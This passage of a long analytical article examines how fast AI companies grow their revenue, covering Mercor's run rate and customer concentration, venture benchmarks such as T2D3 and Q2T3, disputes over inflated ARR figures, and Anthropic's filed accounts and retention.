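The booked figure of $614 million is about 9% lower, so the two are roughly compatible. The difference suggests growth was slower in the spring and then jumped. If Mercor earned $167 million in June, it earned an average of only $89 million a month from January to May. Doubling the half-year's revenue gives $1.2 billion a year, well below the $2 billion that June's revenue implies. Sacra's later estimate of $3 billion suggests June was not a one-off spike.

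Foody and Fortune both call the $2 billion "ARR", but Mercor mostly bills for hours worked, not for subscriptions. A customer can stop ordering work at short notice, as Meta did in the spring.

### A few large customers and a data breach

Companies that build AI models paid Mercor about $559 million in the first half of 2026, or about 91% of its revenue. All other customers paid $55 million. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information.

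In March, attackers got into Mercor's systems through malware planted in LiteLLM, a free software library that many AI developers use. A hacking group called Lapsus$ later claimed to have four terabytes of data. According to SiliconANGLE, the stolen files included contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans and recordings of job interviews. Mercor says the attack affected a very limited subset of sensitive information. Gazetteer SF counted at least seven class-action lawsuits over the breach.

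Meta, then a large customer, reportedly paused all its work with Mercor and had not returned by late July. Yet Mercor's run rate doubled between February and June, so other customers must have more than replaced Meta's spending. Foody told Fortune that "every frontier lab has expanded their relationship with us since the data breach", which can't be right if Meta counts as a frontier lab.

Mercor has large rivals, which weakens Lazarus's suggestion that customers may have stayed because no other supplier operated at this scale. At least one rival was growing even faster. The Information reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had nearly $1 billion in annualized gross revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January and $5 million to $10 million a year earlier. Another competitor, Micro1, went from $7 million to $100 million in ARR during 2025. AI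 developers seem to have been buying from several suppliers at once, so Mercor's growth probably came more from their rising spending than from anything unusual about Mercor.

Mercor also gained business when a competitor lost customers. Scale AI, an older supplier of training data, had about $870 million in revenue in 2024. When Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, OpenAI and Google stopped working with it because Meta competes with them. Contrary Research says that Mercor, Surge AI and other suppliers quickly took over that work. Part of Mercor's growth that year therefore came from customers moving their spending away from Scale AI.

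Mercor told investors that it expected AI startups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. It made these forecasts while raising money. Training environments may raise the margin because Mercor can sell the same simulated software to several customers, but people still have to write the tasks.

### The $20 billion round

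Mercor announced the funding in November, four months after the first reports. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says the company raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. The investors include Nvidia and Salesforce. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor did not name a lead investor. Some of the money went to employees who sold shares. Mercor has not said how much, so the amount the company received is unknown.

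Foody gave no new revenue figure in the announcement. If Sacra's estimate of $3 billion is right, Mercor had already passed the $2.8 billion it told investors to expect by the end of the year. But its growth has slowed. The run rate rose 50% in the four months after June, compared with 100% in the four months before. At the newer pace, it would take about seven months to double.

| Date | Valuation | Gross run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate |
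|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $2 billion | $75 million | 27 |
| October 2025 | $10 billion | $500 million (September) | 20 |
| July 2026 (talks) | $20 billion | $2 billion | 10 |
| November 2026 | $20 billion | $3 billion (estimate) | 7 |

Mercor's valuation rose tenfold between February 2025 and November 2026, while its revenue run rate rose about fortyfold. Investors were therefore paying about a quarter as much for each dollar of revenue in November 2026 as in February 2025. With a 33% gross margin, the November valuation was about 20 times net revenue.

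### How Mercor compares with the companies Stripe measured

In its 2024 comparison, Stripe counts months from a company's first sale. Mercor made its first sale soon after its founding in January 2023, so counting from the founding slightly overstates how long Mercor took to reach each revenue milestone.

| Milestone | Mercor, from founding | Stripe's leading AI companies | Stripe's leading SaaS companies |
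|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Under 12 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| $30 million | About 23 months | About 20 months | Well over 60 months |

By this measure, Mercor grew at a typical pace for the leading group until the end of 2024. Gross accounting doesn't explain its lead over SaaS companies. If Mercor kept 30% of its billings, its net run rate reached $30 million in March 2025, when its gross run rate reached $100 million. That was 26 months after its founding, less than half the time the SaaS companies took. Mercor's exceptional growth came later, and Stripe hasn't published a typical time to $1 billion or $2 billion for comparison.

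Mercor may not be in Stripe's figures. Stripe says Mercor uses Connect, a product for marketplaces, to verify and pay experts, and Mercor tells its contractors that Stripe is its main way of making recurring payments to them. Stripe's growth figures count the money a company receives, so they would not include these payments. Handshake also pays its experts through Stripe, from an account it funds itself, and those deposits are not sales. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily pay Mercor's invoices by bank transfer, which Stripe would not record.

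Even if those payments do go through Stripe, Mercor was probably too small to matter in the older comparison. If its run rate grew steadily from $1 million in April 2024 to $34.6 million at the end of that year, it was about $4 million in late July, when Stripe drew up its list. By 2026 Mercor was big enough to affect the aggregate AI Index, though the index caps any one company's weight at 5%. Mercor's run rate doubled in four months, but the company could hardly move the median, which covers thousands of businesses and has been growing at 41% a year.

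## How do investors use revenue speed to judge AI companies?

Venture capital firms compare a startup's growth with benchmarks based on earlier successes, and in 2025 some published higher benchmarks for AI companies. Investors pay more for AI startups than for others, but it is hard to tell how much of that premium is for fast revenue growth, and some of the biggest funding rounds have gone to companies with nothing yet to sell.

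### The older SaaS yardsticks

Before AI, a common standard for the best startups selling to businesses was reaching $1 million in ARR within 12 months, according to *What “Working” Means in the Era of AI Apps* (Moore and Andrusko, 2025). Startups selling to consumers often didn't try to earn money until they had millions of users.

For later growth, investors used "triple, triple, double, double, double", or T2D3. Agrawal (2015), in *Helping Entrepreneurs “Triple, Triple, Double, Double, Double” to a Billion-Dollar Company*, starts the sequence at $2 million in ARR, which he says usually takes a year or two to reach:

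$2 million → $6 million → $18 million → $36 million → $72 million → $144 million

McKenzie's rule of thumb follows the same sequence from a lower starting point. The goal was a $1 billion valuation, about 7 times the final ARR. Agrawal, an investor at Battery Ventures, shows that seven SaaS companies, including Salesforce and Zendesk, roughly followed this path. But he picked companies that had already succeeded, so his chart can't show how many others grew as fast and then failed. He also names three successful companies that grew differently.

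The Rule of 40 adds a company's yearly growth rate to its profit margin, and a company passes if the total is at least 40%. A company that grows 20% with a 20% margin passes, and so does one that grows 60% while losing 20 cents on each dollar of revenue. The rule hardly limits losses at very fast-growing companies. A company that triples its revenue in a year has grown 200%, so it can lose $1.60 on each dollar of revenue and still pass.

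### The newer AI yardsticks

Moore and Andrusko, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), report that the median startup selling AI to businesses reached more than $2 million in ARR in its first year, and the median consumer AI startup reached $4.2 million. The business startups took a median of nine months after first earning revenue to raise their Series A, typically the first round that sets a formal valuation. *Top 25 % AI startups reach $5+ million ARR in 12 months* (2025) notes that a16z sorted each column of its table separately, so the company with the median revenue may not be the one with the median fundraising time.

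The figures cover hundreds of companies that a16z had met and "spent significant time with", which is a very select group. On Stripe, 0.5% of US companies selling AI applications pass $1 million in payments within a year. ARR of $1 million is easier to reach than $1 million in payments, but the difference between the two groups is still very large.

*The State of AI 2025* (Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues, Bessemer Venture Partners, August 2025) sorted 20 fast-growing AI startups into two types. "Supernovas" grow explosively, often with thin margins and customers who can easily leave. "Shooting Stars" look more like excellent SaaS companies, and for them Bessemer proposed replacing the T2D3 benchmark with "quadruple, quadruple, triple, triple, triple", or Q2T3.

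The table applies both rules to a company with $3 million in ARR after its first year. The averages for the two types come from the slides accompanying Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues' *State of AI* (2025).

| Year | T2D3 | Q2T3 | Average Shooting Star | Average Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $9 million | $12 million | $12 million | $125 million |
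| 3 | $27 million | $48 million | $40 million | – |
| 4 | $54 million | $144 million | $103 million | – |
| 5 | $108 million | $432 million | – | – |
| 6 | $216 million | $1.3 billion | – | – |

The Shooting Stars fell short of Bessemer's own rule by the third year, but by the fourth they had almost twice the ARR that T2D3 would give them. Bennett and colleagues admit that they did not have five years of data. Even the fourth-year figure of $103 million is a doubtful guide to the current boom. ChatGPT was less than three years old when the study appeared, so the figure must come from companies that started selling before ChatGPT, or include forecasts.

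Bessemer and a16z both own stakes in AI startups, and reports of record growth can raise the value of those stakes. Bessemer had invested more than $1 billion in AI startups since 2023, and the growth chart in its slides is labeled as coming from "portfolio data". a16z says in a general disclaimer that some of its information comes from companies it has funded and that it has not independently verified that information.

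Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026) provides a broader check, drawing on more than 10,000 companies. Startups use the firm's software to report to their investors. Among companies with $1 million to $20 million in annualized revenue, the median AI company grew 73% in the year to the end of 2025, compared with 39% for the rest. Above $20 million, the medians were 30% for AI companies and 27% for the rest. The typical AI company on the platform therefore did not double its revenue that year, let alone quadruple it.

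Investors have kept raising the revenue they expect from startups. The median US startup that raised a Series A in 2025, counting both AI and other companies, had $2.8 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), up from $2.3 million in 2024 and about $1 million in 2021, according to Silicon Valley Bank data in Walker's *1M ARR No Longer Gets You Series A Meetings in 2025* (2026). Walker's *Revenue Growth That Impressed VCs in 2021 No Longer Cuts It* (February 2026) quotes Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst: "Going from $1M to $3M to $9M is not interesting." That growth matches the first two steps of T2D3, in which a startup triples its annual revenue twice and then doubles it three times.

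### Do faster growers get higher prices?

An investor has good reason to pay more for a company that grows faster. Suppose two startups each earn $10 million a year, and next year one will triple its revenue while the other will grow 30%. If an investor pays $200 million for the first (20 times current revenue) and $80 million for the second (8 times), the prices are nearly the same relative to next year's revenue, at 6.7 times and 6.2 times.

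The growth rates in that example are invented, but the multiples are real. *AI Startups Keep Their Market Edge in Q3 2025* (2025), by the law firm Fenwick, gives revenue multiples of 20 for AI startups and 8 for others. Fenwick attributes part of the gap to AI's larger share of funding rounds of $100 million or more.

The premium continued into 2026. In the first quarter, the median AI startup raising a Series A had a pre-money valuation of $78 million, 84% more than other startups, according to PitchBook data reported by Business Today (2026). The premium was 55% at Series B and rose again in later rounds.

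All these figures compare AI startups with other startups, so they can't separate what investors pay for fast revenue from what they pay out of enthusiasm for AI. Competition among investors also affects prices. The median valuation in seed rounds, when startups usually have little revenue, has more than doubled since 2021, to $18.4 million. PitchBook (2026) attributes rising prices to large funds crowding into the same "top" deals. Rounds of at least $100 million made up 87.5% of US venture funding in the first half of 2026, according to Dina's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026).

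Revenue growth alone doesn't guarantee a higher price. Zhipu's run rate was climbing in the summer of 2026, but the price at which it sold new shares fell 55%, from HK$1,588 in July to HK$714 in September. 虎嗅网 also reports that Jefferies, an investment bank, cut its valuation of AI developers' usage-based business from 50 times ARR to 30 times. In the same month, the private company DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $74 billion, about 74 times its annualized revenue. Mercor's valuation rose much more slowly than its revenue.

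Investors react strongly to the revenue figure itself. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported OpenAI's net revenue figure, nearly $50 billion, instead of the grossed-up one. The Nasdaq, which had opened lower, ended the day down 1.25%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 8% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

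OpenAI was then seeking a valuation of $1.43 trillion. A PitchBook analyst valued it at closer to $1 trillion and wrote that OpenAI needed a $70 billion annual revenue run rate by the end of the year to help close the gap (PitchBook, *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling*, 2026). The asking price is about 20 times that revenue. The same multiple on $50 billion gives roughly $1 trillion, so investors who paid the full price would be paying for growth that had not yet happened.

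Buyers of whole companies have paid less relative to revenue. Ansari (2026), in *AI Valuation Multiples 2026*, found that private AI companies sold between 2015 and 2025 fetched a median of 7.4 times revenue, compared with 3.4 times for private software companies in general. But only 22 AI sales had a published multiple, and nine of those were below the software median.

Standard Metrics offers another reason to care about speed. It concludes that a company that doesn't pass $1 million in annualized revenue within a year or two almost certainly never will. About 15% of companies below that level pass it each year. Those companies grow at a median of more than 200% while still below it, whereas revenue at the rest stays flat. Some of this difference is expected, since a company has to grow to pass $1 million, but the flat revenue at the other companies supports the conclusion.

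### Investors who put retention and margins first

The firms that publish growth benchmarks don't recommend judging a company by growth alone. Bennett and colleagues write that early hypergrowth "means less now than ever before", and they call the slower-growing Shooting Stars the most important benchmark for founders.

Gross margins are one reason not to judge AI companies by revenue speed alone. Supernovas average about 25% and Shooting Stars about 60%. In its second year, the average Supernova has ten times the ARR of the average Shooting Star, but only about four times as much left after direct costs ($31 million compared with $7 million). By its fourth year, the average Shooting Star has $62 million left, if its margin stays the same.

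The other reason is retention, which investors can't observe for long in a young company. Moore and Andrusko say that a16z often has at most 12 months of usage and retention data when it considers a Series A. They expect investors in later rounds to rely more on traditional software measures, and they warn that fast growth won't make up for customers who leave.

Many people try an AI product briefly out of curiosity, so a16z suggests measuring retention from the third month, dividing what remains in month 12 by what remained in month 3. If a product starts with 1,000 paying customers and has 600 in month 3 and 540 in month 12, ordinary retention is 54%, but a16z's measure gives 90%. This may better predict how long the remaining customers will stay, but it leaves out the 400 customers lost by month 3, whose payments may have helped the startup reach its first revenue milestone.

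The venture firm CRV (2026) tells founders that investors now judge revenue, retention and efficiency together, against specific thresholds. Walker, who analyses startup data at Carta, objects to treating the biggest funds' demands as universal. In *2M ARR in Ten Days The New AI Standard VCs Demand*, he estimates that at least 95% of venture funds are not "mega-funds" and says many investors will back companies with impressive growth and real margins, even if their growth falls short of the top 1%.

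### Companies priced before they have revenue

Investors can't use revenue speed to value a company that hasn't sold anything. Intel Capital's *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent* says they examine factors such as the founders' experience, market size, the technology and the competition. Once a company earns predictable revenue, that revenue becomes "a powerful anchor for valuation".

The same investor can use both approaches. In July 2025, a16z's *How Enterprise AI Startups Are Rewriting the Benchmarks* announced an investment in Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI developer that had not released a product. The article cited the team's research record, including work on ChatGPT, as the reason for investing and did not mention revenue.

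Such rounds became more prominent in 2026. According to Shen's *VCs are minting decacorns at a record pace* (2026), the average time from launch to a $10 billion valuation fell by nearly half, and some companies got there "literally overnight". A company that reaches that valuation overnight has had no time to build revenue. International Business Times' *10 Rising AI Companies to Watch in 2027* (2026) includes Discovery Loop, founded by Jeff Dean, long one of Google's leading AI researchers. The article predicts that investors in this new group of companies will look for stronger revenue, products and research results in 2027, so a founder's reputation may only delay investors' demand for revenue.

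AI developers also need money for computing before they can sell a model. Ten of the 15 largest funding rounds in business software from 2023 to 2025 went to AI labs, according to SaaStr's account of a report by the investor Sapphire Ventures. Some of the labs already had large revenues, so not all of the rounds were bets on founders alone.

Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026) ranks established AI companies on revenue, valuation, market share, people and culture. Six of its top ten carry a "High Revenue" tag. Because valuation counts, investors can raise a company's rank simply by paying a high price for it.

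### How one company can report three ARR figures

When investors reward speed, startups have a reason to announce it. *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that founders began posting spectacular ARR figures on X in 2024, and that investors described intense pressure on others to match them. Chang notes that the debate over these figures also concerns how startups present their growth to employees and customers. For example, a job candidate who will be paid partly in shares has an interest in the company's growth.

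Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were reporting recurring revenue that included pilots, one-time deals or contracts that had not started. One founder claimed $325,000 in ARR based on a two-week pilot. The customer may have paid only $12,500, which comes to $325,000 when multiplied by 26 to cover a year. Palazzolo reports that other startups include one-off consulting fees in ARR (*AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses*) or pitch investors on "contracted ARR", which counts signed contracts before the customer receives the service (*The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR*).

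A hypothetical startup ends its first year with 40 customers who each pay $25,000 a year. Five other companies are each paying $10,000 a month for three-month pilots. In December, the startup earned $25,000 from a one-off set-up project. Two large companies have signed contracts worth $700,000 a year each, but their service won't start until spring.

| Source of revenue | ARR, strictly counted | Run rate (December × 12) | Contracted ARR |
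|---|---|---|---|
| Active subscriptions | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Pilots | – | $0.6 million | – |
| Set-up project | – | $0.3 million | – |
| Signed contracts, not yet started | – | – | $1.4 million |
| **Total called "ARR"** | **$1 million** | **$1.9 million** | **$2.4 million** |

The founder could call any of these totals "ARR". The strict figure only just meets the old SaaS standard, while contracted ARR is above a16z's median for AI startups. At 20 times revenue, the company would be valued at $20 million, $38 million or $48 million, depending on which total is used.

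Contracted ARR can be useful if the customers are firmly committed. Garfinkle reports that 80 to 90% of signed contract value typically turned into ARR in the SaaS era. At that rate, the two contracts would add $1.1 million to $1.3 million. But some AI contracts let the customer leave after three months without giving a reason. If both customers did so, the company would be back to $1 million.

### Disputes and proposed standards

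Cluely, which makes an AI assistant for meetings and other tasks and had raised money from a16z, became the best-known case of a false ARR claim. Its chief executive, Roy Lee, told TechCrunch in the summer of 2025 that its ARR had doubled in a week to $7 million. In March 2026, Lee admitted that this was untrue and gave the real figure as $5.2 million, according to Telecomlive's *Silicon Valley’s hottest AI metric is also its least trusted*. Cluely's run rate, a looser measure, was also below $7 million, at $6.3 million, according to a breakdown of Lee's figures by the consultancy Development Corporate.

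Other disputes involve figures that are accurate under some definition. MiniMax's one-week run rate, for example, was 3.4 times its average pace in the first half of 2026. In April, Scott Stevenson, the founder of the legal AI company Spellbook, called contracted ARR "a huge scam in AI startups" because some companies presented future contracts as current revenue. In response, *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics* defined ARR and contracted ARR separately and suggested questions for investors to ask.

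No regulator settles these arguments. Bang reports for Bloomberg that the US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't define ARR. Private startups don't file quarterly accounts with the commission either, and Garfinkle adds that investors don't necessarily audit the companies they fund.

Some investors want to abandon the measure. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that investors should create new metrics for AI companies, and Priya Saiprasad of Touring Capital said they should stop using SaaS terms altogether. Garfinkle found broad support for judging companies by retention, daily use and profit per customer. These proposals don't specify exactly what a startup should publish.

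A startup could prevent most of the confusion by publishing its latest month's revenue, distinguishing subscriptions from pilots and one-off work, and separately listing contracts that have not started. It would also need to say whether the figures are gross or net.

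## Does revenue that arrives quickly last?

Fast growth alone doesn't show whether revenue will last, because a company can lose customers quickly and still grow if new ones arrive faster. The strongest evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which made its accounts public in October 2026 before selling shares. Its booked revenue was in line with the run rates it had announced, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But Anthropic is unusually successful, and one investor says that many fast-growing companies have stalled at around $30 million.

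### How a company can grow while losing customers

Suppose two companies each have $10 million in annual revenue and add $10 million of new sales a year. One keeps 90% of its existing revenue each year and the other keeps 50%. A third company also keeps 50% but adds $20 million of new sales a year.

| Annual revenue | Keeps 90%, adds $10 million | Keeps 50%, adds $10 million | Keeps 50%, adds $20 million |
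|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| After 1 year | $19 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| After 2 years | $27.1 million | $17.5 million | $32.5 million |
| After 3 years | $34.4 million | $18.8 million | $36.3 million |
| After 4 years | $41 million | $19.4 million | $38.1 million |
| After 5 years | $46.9 million | $19.7 million | $39.1 million |
| Upper limit | $100 million | $20 million | $40 million |

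The first two companies are fairly close after a year, but after five years the first is more than twice as large. The second can never pass $20 million, because at that size it would lose $10 million a year, as much as it adds. The limit is annual new sales divided by the share of revenue lost each year.

The third company reaches $30 million in its second year, a year before the first company, but it falls behind in the fourth year and can never pass $40 million. Someone who judged the companies by how soon they reached $30 million would pick the third.

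A subscription business can lose nearly half its revenue in a year even if its monthly losses look small. In McKenzie's example, 5% of customers leave each month, so 54% remain after a year.

### Do AI companies keep their customers?

Moore and Andrusko wrote in June 2025 that a smaller share of users may pay for AI consumer products than for older ones, but that those who do pay "retain just as well". They drew on data from hundreds of companies but published no retention rates. Many of those companies were also too young to test the claim well. A customer with an annual contract usually can't leave until the year ends, so a startup in its first year could show perfect retention even if every customer planned to leave.

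Usage pricing also lets a customer cut its spending by 90% without cancelling. In *AI revenue comes in hot. But can it stick?* (Garfinkle, 2025), the investor Lily Lyman says that fast AI revenue is real but is weaker evidence of lasting value than ARR was for companies selling SaaS to large businesses. Those contracts were hard to win, so a signed one was stronger evidence.

For companies that charge by usage, customers' spending is more informative than the number of customers. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900% on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A group that spent $1 million a year earlier was therefore spending about $9 million.

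Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold over the same year. If the 900% covers all its customers over a similar period, customers it already had a year earlier provided almost three-quarters of its third-quarter revenue. A company that has to keep replacing customers who leave would get a much smaller share from existing customers.

But net retention can be high even when many customers leave. Suppose ten customers each spend $1 million. If five leave and the other five increase their spending to $18 million each, net retention is 900%.

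The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over 12 months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Some of the added customers must be older ones that crossed the threshold. For example, a customer that spent $12,000 the year before would now count if its spending had increased ninefold.

Anthropic also has to keep winning its customers' spending with new products. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Most of this probably comes from existing customers who switch to the newest version of Claude, but they could switch to a competitor's model instead. Moore and Andrusko saw a similar dependence on new models at consumer AI companies that train their own. At many of them, revenue jumps after a release and can then stay flat until the next one.

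### Why AI companies keep less of each dollar

A conventional SaaS program needs very little computing to show a customer a page of accounts, but a language model needs much more to answer a request. It processes the customer's text, then produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires calculations with billions of stored numbers. An AI agent may repeat this hundreds of times to finish one task. The seller either pays for the chips and electricity or pays another company to run the model.

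When margins are low, customers must stay longer to repay what a company spent to win them. Suppose a customer pays $50 a month for 20 months, or $1,000 in total. After direct costs, a SaaS company with a 90% gross margin keeps $900. An AI company keeps $600 at a 60% margin, the average for Bessemer's "Shooting Stars", and $250 at 25%, the average for its faster-growing "Supernovas". If each company spent $400 on advertising to win the customer, only the one with the 25% margin would lose money. It would need the customer to stay for 32 months to break even.

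Before Anthropic's accounts became public, PitchBook (2026) used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate that the company's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. PitchBook also calculated that a margin below 35% would reduce Anthropic's fair value by 70 to 81%.

Anthropic's accounts support a figure of roughly that size. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which means that computing costs fell from $1.45 to $0.48 per dollar of revenue.

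That left 52 cents. According to Axios's source, about 6 to 10% of Anthropic's revenue goes to its sales partners. Subtracting that leaves 42 to 46 cents, close to PitchBook's estimate. The true gross margin may be higher, because some of the computing probably goes into developing new models rather than serving customers.

Anthropic's margins got worse in the third quarter. It had to buy $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the operating margin still fell from 19% to 15%. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter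 to the third, but operating profit on this adjusted basis rose by only about $0.25 billion.

### Did Anthropic earn what its run rates promised?

Many startups announce run rates that nobody outside the company can check. Outsiders can check Anthropic's against its filing, because US rules require such a filing to include audited annual accounts, although the figures for 2026 are unaudited.

In the table below, the quarterly figures for the end of 2025 and the start of 2026 come from subtracting the other published quarters from totals for longer periods. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the first two run rates. The third is a calculation from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

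| Date | Run rate | Revenue booked that quarter × 4 | Revenue booked the next quarter × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $9 billion | $8.2 billion | $18.9 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $46.2 billion | $67.8 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | $67.8 billion | Not yet published |

Each run rate is a little above the annualized revenue for its quarter, as expected at a growing company. The first two were far below Anthropic's annualized revenue for the next quarter, so anyone who used them as forecasts would have underestimated its revenue.

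By 31 October, Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. One unusually busy month can therefore inflate the run rate. Anthropic warns that holidays can also affect the figure and that nobody has independently verified it.

Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers it doesn't want to keep. The company estimated that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If that share applies to the first nine months, it amounts to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

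The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Cash flow is more useful for judging whether customers paid. Anthropic's operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in those six months, compared with a net outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier.

### How dependent is Anthropic on a few customers?

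Anthropic's five largest customers provided roughly $8.3 billion, or about 25% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of average size would cost Anthropic about 5% of its revenue. Mercor is far more exposed because about 91% of its revenue comes from companies that build AI models.

Anthropic depends more heavily on its sales channels. Nearly half its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Stripe's records therefore leave out much of the growth of one of its best-known customers.

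Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases over the next two decades, mostly for computing, according to Rijo. If the payments were spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, or 55% of Anthropic's October run rate, which is about the same share of revenue as it spent on computing in the first half of 2026. It could therefore afford the commitments if its revenue held steady, but not if customers left in large numbers. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in seven large computing contracts that Tully examined.

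### Why forecasts for Anthropic differ so much

Anthropic is the clearest case of a fast start followed by years of fast growth. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. But Anthropic warned investors, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates."

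Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the summer, as growth in Stripe's AI Index did later. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Without price cuts and discounts, third-quarter revenue would have been about $600 million higher, but growth would still have been only 52%.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames competition for much of the slowdown. He writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer. If he is right about competition, businesses that pay by usage can move their spending within months.

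Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the first figures are consistent with that. The run rate rose about 11% a month between late May and the end of September, then 14% in October.

Forecasts vary widely because there is so little history. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that Anthropic would earn about $82 billion in the next year if the third-quarter slowdown continued, but $193 billion if it grew at the slowest of eight rates measured from the filing. The lower forecast already looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic had an $81 billion run rate on 31 October and would reach $82 billion over the next year with almost no further growth.

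Investors bet on further growth when Anthropic listed in November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Does early speed predict later size?

Early speed should matter. In the example of the three companies, doubling new sales also doubled the limit on a company's size, so a company that sells twice as fast will end up larger unless it also loses at least twice the share of its revenue each year. Standard Metrics found something similar among the smallest companies. Those that don't pass $1 million within a year or two almost never do.

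Garfinkle's article from March 2025 provides a small test because it named four AI companies with remarkable early growth before anyone could know how they would turn out. Stripe's 2026 talk and the AI 100 ranking by Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer show what happened to three of them.

| Company | Reported in March 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $100 million in ARR after one year | $2 billion run rate by April 2026 |
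| Lovable | $17 million in ARR after three months | $400 million by April 2026 |
| ElevenLabs | Nearly $100 million in ARR after about two years | $22 billion valuation in November 2026 |

Cursor's revenue grew about 20-fold and Lovable's about 24-fold in just over a year. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is harder to judge because the figure for it is a valuation, not revenue, and the company hasn't confirmed it. Garfinkle credits Midjourney, the fourth company, with $200 million in ARR in under three years, while Contrary Research credits it with $500 million. Because these figures come from different sources, we can't tell from them whether Midjourney kept growing.

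This is the best evidence that earning revenue quickly predicts keeping it, because nobody chose these companies based on how they did after March 2025. But the sample is tiny, the companies were already famous, and they reported their own revenue.

In the same article, Rebecca Lynn of Canvas Ventures says her firm has watched many companies grow very fast to about $30 million "and then flatline". She doesn't name them, and a private company has little reason to announce that it has stopped growing. A company that adds $15 million of new sales a year and keeps half its existing revenue each year would level off at $30 million. That is also the highest milestone in Stripe's 2024 comparison, so a company could pass every milestone Stripe timed and then stop growing.

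Larger companies can suffer setbacks too, sometimes for reasons unrelated to their product. Scale AI lost OpenAI and Google as customers in 2025 because Meta had invested in it.

A better test would take every AI company that passed $5 million in annualized revenue in 2024, including those that later failed, and compare how long each took to reach that level with how much it earned two years later. Stripe could run this test for sales on its platform, because its payment records cover companies that stalled as well as those that kept growing.
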